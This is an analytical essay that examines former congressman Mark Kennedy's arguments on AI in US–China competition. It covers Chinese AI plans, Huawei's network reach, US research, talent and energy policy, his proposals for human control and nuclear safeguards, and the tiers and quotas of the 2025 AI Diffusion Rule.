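# Mark Kennedy's arguments on artificial intelligence in US–China strategic competition

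## Who Mark Kennedy is and why he thinks AI will decide the rivalry with China

Mark Kennedy is a former Republican congressman from Minnesota who directs the Wahba Initiative for Strategic Competition (WISC), a research program at New York University. Since late 2024 he has argued in speeches, policy briefs and submissions to the US government that artificial intelligence will largely settle the economic and military rivalry between the United States and China. In 2024 he wrote mainly about keeping a technological lead, but by 2026 he held that the country whose AI systems the rest of the world adopts will win, even if another country has better technology.

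### Career and writings on AI

Kennedy worked in business, including at the food company Pillsbury, before he entered the House of Representatives in 2001. He left in 2007 and later ran the University of North Dakota and the University of Colorado. The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, made him founding director of WISC, then called the Wahba Institute for Strategic Competition. The NYU Development Research Institute (2025) launched the current version in September of that year, again under Kennedy. Both versions began with gifts from Sadek Wahba, who chairs the infrastructure investment firm I Squared Capital, or from the Wahba Foundation.

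His main texts on AI are these:

- November 25, 2024: Kennedy's *Ten Steps to Win the AI Race* (2024), a speech at Harvard. The Wilson Center published a revised version on December 4.
- January 24, 2025: *America's AI Strategy*, an attack on the AI Diffusion Rule, the US rule of that month that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how much AI computing power each could receive.
- March 17, 2025: *A Strategic Vision for US AI Leadership*, his submission to the White House for its AI Action Plan.
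- April 22, 2025: *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, another speech at Harvard.
- August 12, 2025: *Two Gaps America Must Close to Win the AI Race*.
- December 11, 2025: *Securing the World's Digital Arteries*, on telecom networks, cables and cloud services in developing countries.
- December 13, 2025: comments on the American AI Exports Program, through which the Commerce Department backs groups of companies selling complete AI systems abroad.
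- March 5, 2026: *From Architecture to Execution*, a policy brief with Jeffrey Kucik.
- April 3, 2026: *America Just Entered the AI Systems Race*.
- May 12, 2026: *Summit Mismatch*, written as President Trump prepared to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing.

A few technical terms recur in Kennedy's arguments. *Compute* means the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and adapt it. In the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a technology official in the Obama White House, compared a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. An *AI stack* is the full set of layers an AI service needs: energy, networks, chips, data centers, models,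 security and applications.

### The vote he regrets

Kennedy begins *Ten Steps* with a vote from his first year in Congress, when he supported keeping normal trade relations with China. This meant charging Chinese goods the same tariffs as goods from most other countries. He now says "Oops" about the beliefs he shared with many others at the time: that the internet would help citizens hold their governments to account, that innovation could not flourish where the state restricted information, and that trade would draw China into the international order.

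He draws three lessons from the years since. The first is that technology has undermined democracy and strengthened authoritarian governments. The second is that China is intent on subverting the "rules-based global order", the trade rules, treaties and institutions that the US did much to build. The third is that closed societies can advance technology. He stated the first lesson without qualification in the speech, but added "in many cases" for publication.

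The lesson about closed societies is the best supported. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee in April, put China's best models only several months or more behind the American frontier. Kennedy would have found that inconceivable in 2001. China's intentions are harder to establish, and *Ten Steps* has little direct evidence on them beyond Chinese efforts to influence international standards bodies. Kennedy also does not ask what a vote against normal trade relations would have achieved. A policy can fall short of its supporters' hopes and still be better than the alternatives, so his regret does not by itself show that separating the two economies is the better course. He does not propose separating them, and he grants in the same essay that continued trade helps to deter Chinese aggression.

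Kennedy argues that the American edge in AI and other technologies "underwrites our economic leadership and our military superiority", and that losing it would put both at risk. He bases his view of China's strength on the work of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In 2021 the commissioners judged China a peer of the US in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications.

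He later widened the claim. In a December 2025 interview for Goldman Sachs, he called technology the "central switchboard" of the rivalry. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's summary, whoever controls the routing of technology, data and computing power will dictate terms in military, economic and informational matters. His latest essay, *Summit Mismatch*, treats AI as one of several systems, alongside energy, logistics and finance, that he expects to shape the balance of power. The idea that AI above all will decide the rivalry fits his earlier essays better.

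### What he says China wants

Kennedy's main evidence is China's 2017 AI development plan, which he fairly describes as an effort to become the world leader in AI by 2030. The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) opens with a call to build a "first-mover advantage". ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* lists the stages: China was to match the leading countries by 2020, with a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan; make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, with an industry worth 400 billion; and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030.

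The plan is weaker evidence for the rest of Kennedy's case, because a government can want to lead an industry without wanting to overturn the international order. The plan's four principles, as listed in DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy*, combine concentrating state resources on major projects with a dominant role for the market and support for open-source sharing. Kennedy attributes Chinese progress to "unwavering focus and immense government resources", but Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

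Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that raises output across the economy, and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He said they designed the 2017 plan and the later "AI Plus" program to put AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. Kennedy can accept most of this, because his case does not depend on AGI and in the Goldman Sachs interview he placed China ahead of the US in putting technology to practical use.

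Kennedy's general point about military use is sound, but his example is poor. To show progress since the 2017 plan, *Ten Steps* cites a hypersonic missile, one that flies at more than five times the speed of sound, which China tested in August 2021. It circled the globe and then maneuvered to its target with a guidance system "likely using AI". Kennedy doesn't explain how the guidance worked, and if it didn't use AI, the test is evidence only about Chinese missiles. In the April 2025 speech he added that China's "civil-military fusion", its policy of drawing civilian firms and laboratories into military work, is fueling an AI-powered buildup, but he again gave no details. Chan's testimony gives him firmer support, since Chan also said that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defense and attack.

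Most recent estimates put China only months behind the United States in AI. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Edelman, in the Brookings discussion, said it was three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asks. The gap in investment is much wider. By Chan's figures, Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The US has therefore kept the lead that Kennedy feared in 2024 it might surrender, but one or two model releases could close the gap.

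### From cheap networks to political leverage

Kennedy attributes Chinese influence abroad more to telecom and cloud services than to AI models. Chinese firms sell networks and cloud services at state-subsidized prices and add cheap loans and training. The Digital Silk Road, China's program of building and financing digital systems in other countries, bundles these offers. Once a country's records and traffic are on Chinese systems, the companies that run them are subject to Chinese law. Kennedy writes that the Cybersecurity Law and the National Intelligence Law compel companies to give the government secret access to data. In *America's AI Strategy*, he argued that Chinese developers could use that data to tailor models to individual countries and entrench themselves further.

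Kennedy's last point is that supplying a country's technology gives China leverage over it. In *Securing the World's Digital Arteries* he imagines a government whose ministries, ports, banks and phone networks all run on Chinese technology. If it defied Beijing, service could slow down, upgrades could arrive late and financing could dry up, and its leaders would know this without being threatened. The supplier also sets the defaults for checking identity, routing payments and keeping logs, which a country can reverse only at great cost. In *Ten Steps* he gives a military example, warning that the heavy presence of the Chinese telecom company Huawei in the Philippines could let Beijing detect American intentions and so weaken the deterrent effect of US forces there.

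Kennedy's confidence that Beijing can obtain the data varies from text to text. In December 2024 he wrote that Chinese laws "compel" access. A month later he wrote, more cautiously, that foreign data on Chinese cloud servers "may not be fully private". By December 2025 he was saying that Beijing can gain a continuous picture of global activity, and that "this is not conjecture". He documents a legal power, but he names the laws without quoting their terms. In these texts he gives no case in which Beijing took data from a foreign network that Huawei had built, or switched one off to punish a government. A cautious government may still refuse the risk, since successful spying rarely becomes public. But a power to demand data from a company does not in itself provide a continuous view of the world's communications. Encryption limits what Beijing could read, as Kennedy partly concedes when he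 turns to metadata, the record of who communicates with whom and when.

In *Ten Steps*, Kennedy asks whether Huawei is "finding opportunities to intercept data to be used for AI training", and is open about not knowing. He finds this easiest to imagine where Huawei operates the equipment for its customer as a managed service. A year later he made the claim outright, writing that patterns in metadata "increasingly train the next generation of artificial intelligence". That seems doubtful for language models, which learn mostly from text and code; traffic records would be more useful to an intelligence agency. Kennedy also applied the "Huawei playbook" to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models, and accused it of "data absorption disguised as digital inclusion". The charge could hold for people who use DeepSeek's own app or cloud service, but not for someone who downloads the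 weights and runs them on a private machine, because the data can stay on that machine.

Kennedy's figures for Huawei's reach also need care. In 2024 he gave the company 35 to 40 percent of the equipment market outside North America. In the December 2025 essay he started from a world share of about one third, assumed that its share in allied countries was close to zero, and concluded that elsewhere it "likely approaches 50 percent". The calculation is correct if allied countries make up a third of the world market (one third divided by two thirds is one half), but he does not say whether they do. He then writes that nearly 85 percent of the world's population communicates on networks where Huawei equipment is deeply embedded. This appears to count everyone outside the American alliance. But even if Huawei has 50 percent of those markets, its competitors supply the other half, and its share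 will differ greatly between countries.

Undersea cables are another of his "arteries", and China's position in them is smaller. *Safeguarding Subsea Cables*, a paper from the Washington research center CSIS, put the Chinese cable builder HMN Technologies' share at 18 percent of the cable length laid worldwide over four years. The Digital Silk Road's target is 60 percent of the fiber-optic cable market.

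Like Kennedy, researchers at JPMorganChase expect infrastructure to bring influence, and they count data advantages and geopolitical leverage among the rewards of supplying much of the developing world. The same reasoning applies to American suppliers. Edelman recalled in the Brookings discussion that the main conversation he heard at the Munich Security Conference was about Europe's dependence on US technology and the fear that Washington might one day cut off access.

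### The dispute over the word "race"

Kennedy uses "race" in several of his titles, but some specialists object to the word. Asked in the Brookings episode whether it fits, Chan said that it "flattens everything and oversimplifies the dynamic". Edelman said that in the United States the idea is closer to a rationalization of policy after the fact. He added that it is more deeply built into politics in China, which gives Kennedy's use of the word some support.

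A sharper version of the objection is that AI companies benefit from the story of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that story from the 2017 plan onward. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned in 2024 that the bill would hand China the lead. The article also describes the Schmidt commission, which Kennedy relies on for evidence of Chinese strength, as "stacked with industry insiders".

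Much of this criticism concerns a race to AGI and largely doesn't apply to Kennedy. The critics' views on adoption are close to his own. Edelman argued that the power of AI lies in spreading it through an economy, and he compared China's open models with its earlier success in 5G phone networks, as Kennedy does. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes an arms race, which depends on secrecy and denial, from a platform race, which has no end and is decided by adoption. It criticizes Washington for putting its money into the arms race.

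Kennedy has more trouble with the complaint about commercial interests. The Transformer article treats the adoption race as a newer form of the same story, one that suits Nvidia and other companies that want to sell abroad. Kennedy's proposals would also help those companies. That does not make him wrong, but it means his agreement with them adds little weight to either side's case. He never answers the charge directly in these texts, but he argues that sales matter to security because foreign revenue pays for the research that keeps the US ahead, and every sale lost to a Chinese competitor pays for that competitor's research instead. He supports rules on bias, privacy and safety but warns, as Zuckerberg did in 2018, that overly strict ones could let China take the lead. Whether a particular rule would do so depends on how much it would slow American companies and how much China would gain,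 and Kennedy does not estimate either.

Kennedy's boldest claim about the race has held up least well. In April 2025 he said that the world was dividing digitally, that "a two-way race has begun", and that countries could no longer realistically take full part in both the American and the Chinese technology systems. But Chan told Congress that many users rely on models from both countries, and that even Airbnb, an American company, runs its customer service agent largely on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. By April 2026 Kennedy himself was describing the networks and cloud systems of many target countries as "often hybrid" and urging the US to design for those conditions. A few months earlier he had told Goldman Sachs that there might be no outright winner, with the US ahead in developing the most advanced technology and China ahead in installations around the world. That forecast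 amounts to a Chinese victory under the test he adopted in April 2026, by which the winner is the country whose systems the world adopts.

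## The strengths he wants the US to build at home, and his views on AI safety

Kennedy thinks denying technology to China will not be enough to preserve the US lead. In *Ten Steps*, he points to Huawei, which developed a new phone chip despite American sanctions and used it to take customers from Apple. He concludes that the US "must sprint to stay ahead" and names four strengths it should invest in: research, talent, computing power and an "innovative ecosystem" of companies, universities and investors.

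### Research funding

Kennedy (2025) argues in *Research Universities Will Determine Who Wins the Tech Marathon* that only the federal government has the patience and money to fund long, risky projects with no obvious product. Universities do this research and train people for it. Some of those people start companies nearby, as Google's founders did while they were doctoral students at Stanford. He traces the internet, Google search, OpenAI's GPT models and Tesla's self-driving software to university laboratories.

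The history is broadly right, but it doesn't support the essay's title. One of the universities he credits, Toronto, is in Canada, and Google bought the start-up that came out of its neural network research. Google's own researchers introduced the transformer, the design GPT models are based on, in 2017. Published research is available to every country, so a country gains a lead from it only if its companies use it sooner or better than others do. Another difficulty is that the yearly budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, is less than 2 percent of what four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026. Kennedy replies that companies pay for applications and neglect the underlying discoveries. That is plausible over the decades he has in mind, but it has little bearing on a gap with China that most estimates put in months.

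His complaint about funding is well founded. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for subsidizing chip factories, also authorized large increases in research spending, but Congress has to appropriate the money in separate bills. Kennedy (2025), in *Red Flags in the Tech Race*, wrote that research agencies were authorized $28.8 billion for fiscal year 2025, while the amount requested was $20.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* confirms that since fiscal 2023 Congress has mostly given the foundation less than it authorized. According to Widder (2026), in *TIP Was Sold as an Addition*, the act authorized $81 billion for the foundation over five years, or about $16 billion a year. The foundation received $8.75 billion in fiscal 2026.

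The outlook for NSF funding has worsened since he wrote. FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) reported that President Trump requested about $4 billion for fiscal 2027 and that a House subcommittee approved $7 billion. According to the American Institute of Physics, Republican members spoke about the need to stay ahead of China before they voted for that cut. In November, McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reported that Senate appropriators wanted a modest increase. Congress has until December 11 to settle the matter or extend the deadline.

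Even money that Congress appropriates may not reach researchers. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), reported that the foundation had withheld $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget. Widder also found that funding for the foundation's six traditional research directorates fell 16 percent between fiscal 2024 and 2026, although its total research account stayed level. Part of that money went to a newer directorate for technology and partnerships.

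### Talent

Kennedy argues that talent matters because the best engineers make the most discoveries, and a country with the most engineers can put discoveries to use faster. He thinks China is aiming for both.

His figures for China's lead in graduates vary with what he counts, and they could all be true. In *Ten Steps* he writes that China graduates twice as many doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as the US. In the universities essay he writes that it graduates "nearly four times as many" STEM students, and by December 2025 he was citing twice as many doctorates in electrical engineering. The footnotes in the Boston Global Forum's *Input for AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of his March 2025 submission to the White House, cite an August 2021 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for the first figure. That paper projected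 about 77,000 Chinese STEM doctorates in 2025 and 40,000 American ones, so Kennedy was presenting a forecast as a count.

The visa figure is more misleading. Kennedy, citing an October 2023 article in The Economist, says that visas for Chinese students and academics have fallen by two-thirds since 2015. But in late 2014 the US began giving Chinese students visas valid for up to five years instead of one. Many applied for the longer visa in 2015 and then did not need to renew it, so the number of visas issued was bound to fall. Enrollment is a better measure of how many students the US has lost. The Institute of International Education counted about 370,000 Chinese students in 2019–20 and about 266,000 in 2024–25, a drop of a little over a quarter. That is still a serious loss, though, as Kennedy says, students from India have made up some of it.

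Kennedy has long wanted the US to spend more on STEM education and be more welcoming to foreign researchers. In *Playing Offense in the Race for Technology Leadership* (2022), he urged Congress to keep the US a "magnet" for talent, with better safeguards. US policy has mostly gone the other way. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, though President Trump said that August that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Kennedy complained that December that the country was becoming less inviting, and noted that the chief executives of Nvidia, Microsoft and Google were all born abroad. He doesn't explain how to tell which Chinese researchers are a security risk, even though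 openness and strict screening conflict most in the fields he cares about.

### Computing power and electricity

Computing is the strongest of his four advantages. In *Ten Steps* he attributes it to superior chips, which export rules help protect. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the US as of May 2025, and that American projects were built faster than those in most other countries.

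Universities own very little of this capacity. Kennedy contrasts Princeton, which bought 300 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, with Meta, which bought 350,000. He proposes a national computing network for research universities, along with better access to large datasets. He cites the National AI Research Resource, through which the National Science Foundation already offers academics some computing time. The network would most help research that companies have no reason to pay for, including independent study of whether their models are safe. It would do little to widen the American lead in frontier models, since even a hundred universities with as many chips as Princeton would together have less than a tenth of Meta's total.

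He also wants a "decisive lead" in three newer kinds of computing. Optical computers use laser light, neuromorphic ones imitate the structure of the brain, and quantum ones exploit the behavior of subatomic particles. He gives no costs or dates and doesn't say which he would fund first. Quantum computers are most promising for a narrow set of problems, such as simulating molecules and breaking codes, so a lead in quantum computing would not automatically carry over to AI.

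By 2026 Kennedy was more worried about electricity than chips. In *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026), he cites an Energy Department estimate that data centers could use up to 12 percent of American electricity by 2028, up from 4.4 percent in 2023. Nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data center capacity planned for 2026 already faced delay or cancellation. Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, used to arrive in 24 to 30 months but now take four or five years. China makes more of this equipment than any other country. Kennedy proposes faster permits and grid connections, more power plants (especially nuclear), transformer production outside China, and data centers that cut their demand when the grid is under strain.

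President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centers. The order helps with only part of the problem, because local governments and utilities control many of the approvals, and faster permits don't shorten the wait for transformers. In June 2026, Carnegie still described grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening constraints. Kennedy has also criticized broad tariffs for raising the cost of components.

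The hardest question is who should pay for new equipment. Kennedy cites a Carnegie Mellon analysis that found data centers and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average American electricity bill by 8 percent by 2030, and by more than 25 percent in the busiest markets. He wants developers and utilities to state openly who will pay, but he does not say who should. Charging developers would make building more expensive, while charging households would increase the opposition he fears.

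Kennedy tends to call whichever input he is writing about the decisive one. In March 2025 he said universities would determine the winner, and in June 2026 he wrote that power "is the race". Both matter, but a government with limited money needs to know which to prioritize.

### The innovation ecosystem and public trust

Kennedy explains the innovation ecosystem in less detail than the other three strengths. He says it needs good datasets that protect privacy, plentiful venture capital, and cooperation between companies, universities and government. Elsewhere he praises a culture willing to "fail fast and learn faster". He gives no figures for any of this.

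He says more about trust, because he expects people's acceptance of AI to determine how fast it spreads. In an annual survey by the public relations firm Edelman, the share of Americans who trusted AI companies fell from 50 to 35 percent between 2019 and 2024, while the global share fell from 61 to 53 percent. This supports his claim that trust fell further in the US. But low trust may not slow adoption, since people often use products from companies they distrust.

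Kennedy would rebuild trust through better public services, more control for users, help for displaced workers, and teaching the public what is at stake in the competition with China. Many Americans seem to want strong oversight instead. HumanXAI (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict AI rules. Of those polled, 80 percent favored human control with strong oversight and corporate accountability, and 10 percent favored fast development with light regulation. Framing the choice this way favors the first option, but majorities of both Trump and Harris voters chose it. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the report of a commission with members from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia, also treats trust as necessary for competing. Its agenda on research, immigration and energy is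 close to Kennedy's, but it also calls for a federal framework with risk tiers and incident reporting.

### Keeping humans in control

Kennedy's fullest treatment of safety is the March 2025 submission. He is agnostic there about artificial general intelligence, calling its possibility and timing "widely debated", but he wants humans in charge either way. Kennedy (2025), in *A Strategic Vision for US AI Leadership*, distinguishes three kinds of control:

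- *Human in the loop*: a person makes the decision directly. His examples are autonomous weapons and medical AI.
- *Human on the loop*: the system runs mostly by itself, but a person can step in. His examples are self-driving cars and AI-assisted financial systems.
- *Human over the loop*: people provide "necessary input or oversight", especially for national security and research models.

The first two are clear and useful, but the third is worded so loosely that it could describe either of them. He also weakens the first. He gives autonomous weapons as an example of a case where direct human decisions are essential, but a page later he says that for the military "human in the loop" will increasingly mean building human judgment into a system's design, without a person intervening in every decision.

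Kennedy argues that AI systems must have shutdown mechanisms that work immediately, above all in weapons, financial trading, infrastructure and medical diagnosis. He says the government must also be able to suspend a dangerous system until its developer corrects it, much as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration handles vehicle recalls. He thinks the US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of the Commerce Department, should lead independent assessments of high-risk models. He also wants public money for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside them.

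These measures are stronger than his reputation as a critic of regulation would suggest, but he leaves practical problems unresolved. Switching off the software that runs a power grid could do more harm than leaving it on, unless operators can take over by hand. Recalls also work badly for open-weight models, because a developer can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded. Kennedy warns in the same submission that people can retrain such models for harmful ends, but he doesn't connect this risk to recalls.

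### AI and nuclear weapons

The submission also recommends exploring agreements with China and Russia to prevent the misuse of AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. Kennedy returned to the subject in a December 2025 speech to the Strategic Deterrent Coalition, published as *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines*.

Kennedy's central example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on September 26, 1983, when a satellite registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Petrov judged the alarm false and did not report it as an attack. Kennedy fears that AI will leave less room for such judgment. Software that combines radar, infrared and satellite data can spread a false alarm instantly and may misclassify a conventional strike as an attack on nuclear forces, and faked video could show a leader giving orders. "You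 cannot deter an algorithm," he says. The leaders who read the algorithm's output can still be deterred, but the danger he describes is that they will act on false information.

Kennedy rightly plays down the statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control nuclear weapons. It created no treaty or means of verification and put no limits on AI in early warning. He goes too far when he says that the US has fewer guardrails with Beijing than it had with Moscow during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only in 1963, in response to the crisis. The later Cold War, with its hotline and arms control talks, is the better comparison.

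He is less hopeful about agreements in the speech than in the submission. The UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution warning about AI in nuclear command, with China in favor and the US against. Kennedy defends the American vote, arguing that nobody could verify compliance, and he thinks true consensus is unlikely. He still asks for crisis communication channels among the US, Russia and China, which don't depend on inspecting anyone's software. His other principles include keeping a human in the loop for every nuclear decision and making military AI auditable, "never black boxes". The auditability requirement would rule out most of today's large neural networks, which researchers only partly understand, yet Kennedy also wants nuclear command systems modernized "at speed".

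### Voluntary rules and the fear of losing to China

Alongside these powers, Kennedy asks for voluntary safety frameworks, voluntary protections for children and industry-led work on bias that avoids "costly and restrictive government audits". These measures are compatible with the powers if companies govern themselves day to day and the government acts only in an emergency. But a government can't suspend a dangerous system unless it learns of the danger in time. Vehicle recalls, which he uses as his model, depend on binding safety standards and a legal duty to report defects, and he leaves out both.

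Kennedy argues that overly strict regulation could let China win. His fullest version of the argument is a February 2025 speech in Paris, which the Wilson Center published as *Preserving the Ideals of the Enlightenment in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he ranked human control of AI first, followed by the democratic model's victory over China's, and then social harms such as bias and job losses. He then said that excessive restrictions "may allow us to maintain control over AI", but asked at what cost. If control really comes first, a restriction that secures it should be worth some loss of speed, so in practice he puts the second priority above the first.

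His evidence is weak. He says that the European Union's AI rules delayed some features from large technology companies and burdened small firms. That harms Europeans, but it doesn't show that the work moved to China. China also regulates AI, requiring companies to pass a security assessment before they offer chatbots to the public. As a better approach, he cites ROOST, a project that gives away open-source safety tools. These tools mainly help online platforms find abusive material, which is worthwhile but has little to do with controlling advanced AI.

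Kennedy's later essays weaken the claim further. In *AI Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026), he wrote that safety standards matter but "do not determine deployment capacity". Four months later he warned that a local backlash over electricity could slow AI more than any regulation. If physical limits are the main constraint on AI, moderate safety rules should do little to slow the US.

### What the US has adopted, and the case for going further

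Federal policy has come closer to Kennedy's voluntary proposals than to his mandatory ones. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main government contact for testing, largely under voluntary agreements. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are also voluntary, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

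The binding rules come from the states. Since January, a California law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). These reporting duties would supply the information needed to use Kennedy's suspension power, but none of these measures creates that power.

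Others want much stronger action on AI safety than Kennedy does. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the need to design AI around human preferences, but Russell draws a different policy conclusion. In a January 2026 talk, summarized in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Russell argued that companies are building AI with essentially no guardrails and that the pressure to keep it that way comes from capital. David Krueger, who helped to establish Britain's AI Safety Institute, goes further in an interview with Mattila, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* He thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie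 Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

Kennedy and these critics disagree mainly about which danger is greater. If Krueger is right, an American victory would not make anyone safe, because a system that escapes human control is equally dangerous whether the US or China built it. Kennedy's best answer is that China might keep developing AI while the US stopped, and that an agreement to stop together would be as hard to verify as the UN resolution he rejects. This is a strong argument against a pause by the US alone, but a much weaker one against audits and incident reports, because they let American companies keep developing AI.

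## His case for narrower export controls on AI chips

Kennedy wants to keep the most advanced AI chips away from China, above all from its military, but he opposes strict limits on selling them to most other countries. Since 2024 he has lowered his estimate of how much the controls on China achieve, but he has not asked the government to lift them.

### From supporting the controls to warning of overreach

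In October 2022 the US barred sales to China of its most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Kennedy defended these controls in his Harvard speech of November 2024. He said that splitting the technology market in two had a downside, but "security must take priority". He also pointed to two gaps in the controls.

The first was high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors depend on. It consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor so that data can move quickly between them. Kennedy quoted an estimate that a model spends more than nine-tenths of its response time moving data, and he suggested restricting this memory too. The Commerce Department did so on December 2, 2024, two days before the Wilson Center published his revised text, which still presented the idea as a suggestion. He noted that such a restriction would fail without the South Korean producers Samsung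 and SK Hynix. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, adds that the US must offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies.

The second gap was cloud computing, which let Chinese companies rent time on restricted chips they could not buy. In the speech, Kennedy said the US should restrict this access, as well as access to advanced AI models. By December he had dropped that proposal and wrote of a "difficult balancing" between security and innovation at home.

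Seven weeks later, Kennedy criticized the AI Diffusion Rule in *America's AI Strategy: Playing Defense While China Plays to Win*, writing that Washington was "overreaching in playing defense" and neglecting offense. This was only a partial reversal, because he still supported the controls on China and had already warned in December that China would gladly take any customer the US excluded.

By the end of 2025 he also doubted the controls on China itself. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, he told Goldman Sachs that they had not been "especially significant" in stopping China and had sped up its already planned move to domestic chips. Yet in April 2026 Kennedy wrote that efforts to control chips and protect frontier models "remain necessary. But they are not sufficient." Both statements can be true if the controls are meant to slow China's military rather than to stop Chinese AI.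 The case for them would then depend on how much delay they cause, which Kennedy does not estimate.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule in the last days of the Biden administration and gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply. In BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials justified it by the danger that advanced models would help hostile states and groups with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The regulatory text from BIS (2025) divides the world into three tiers:

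- *Top tier*: the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could receive chips there with little more than a one-time certificate.
- *Middle tier*: most other countries. Exporters needed licenses, which BIS would normally grant until the country reached a quota and then refuse.
- *Restricted tier*: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others. BIS would normally refuse a license.

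BIS set the quota at 790 million units of processing performance per country for 2025 to 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* equates 26.9 million units with about 1,700 advanced chips, so the quota allowed roughly 50,000 chips. A government that gave the US security assurances could get up to double that quota. Individual customers could also buy about 1,700 chips a year without a license.

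Companies could avoid the quota by obtaining trusted status for their data centers. A company with *national* status could install up to about 320,000 chips in one approved country by 2027 without counting toward that country's quota. *Universal* status was for companies from the top tier, which could then build in any country outside the restricted tier. Both required tight security, no ties to the Chinese military, no dependence on advanced Chinese chips, and a report twice a year on where the chips were. Applicants for national status also had to show how they could prove the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals take to travel between a chip and nearby secure servers, since a quick reply means the chip cannot be far away.

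An American company with universal status had to keep at least 50 percent of its computing power in the United States. American and allied companies with that status could place no more than 25 percent outside the top tier of countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it.

For example, an American cloud company with 100 units of computing power would have to keep at least 50 at home. It could put all of the other 50 in Germany and Japan, but no more than 25 in the middle tier. To use all 25, it would have to build in at least four middle-tier countries. It could put 7 units each in India, Brazil and Poland and 4 in Indonesia. To put 10 units in India, it would first have to grow to about 143 units overall, because 10 is 7 percent of 143.

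The rule also restricted exports of the weights of advanced closed models, and BIS would normally refuse to let companies from outside the top tier have them. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model that took less computing to train than a model as capable as the best open one. Each stronger open-weight release, Chinese or American, would therefore exempt more closed models.

Even this rule did not fully close the cloud gap. Trusted data centers needed permission to train the most advanced models for customers from outside the top tier, but they could still rent out chips for *inference*, or running finished models.

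### Kennedy's objections to the caps

Kennedy argues that the quotas insulted friends of the United States. He writes that 22 members of NATO, including Poland and Greece, were missing from the top tier. The correct number is 19, since the official list contains 13 of the 32 members, counting the United States. He correctly states that 17 of the European Union's 27 members were missing. The smaller NATO number barely weakens his point, because the United States had promised to defend Poland, and Poland's digital minister called the rule "a bad signal".

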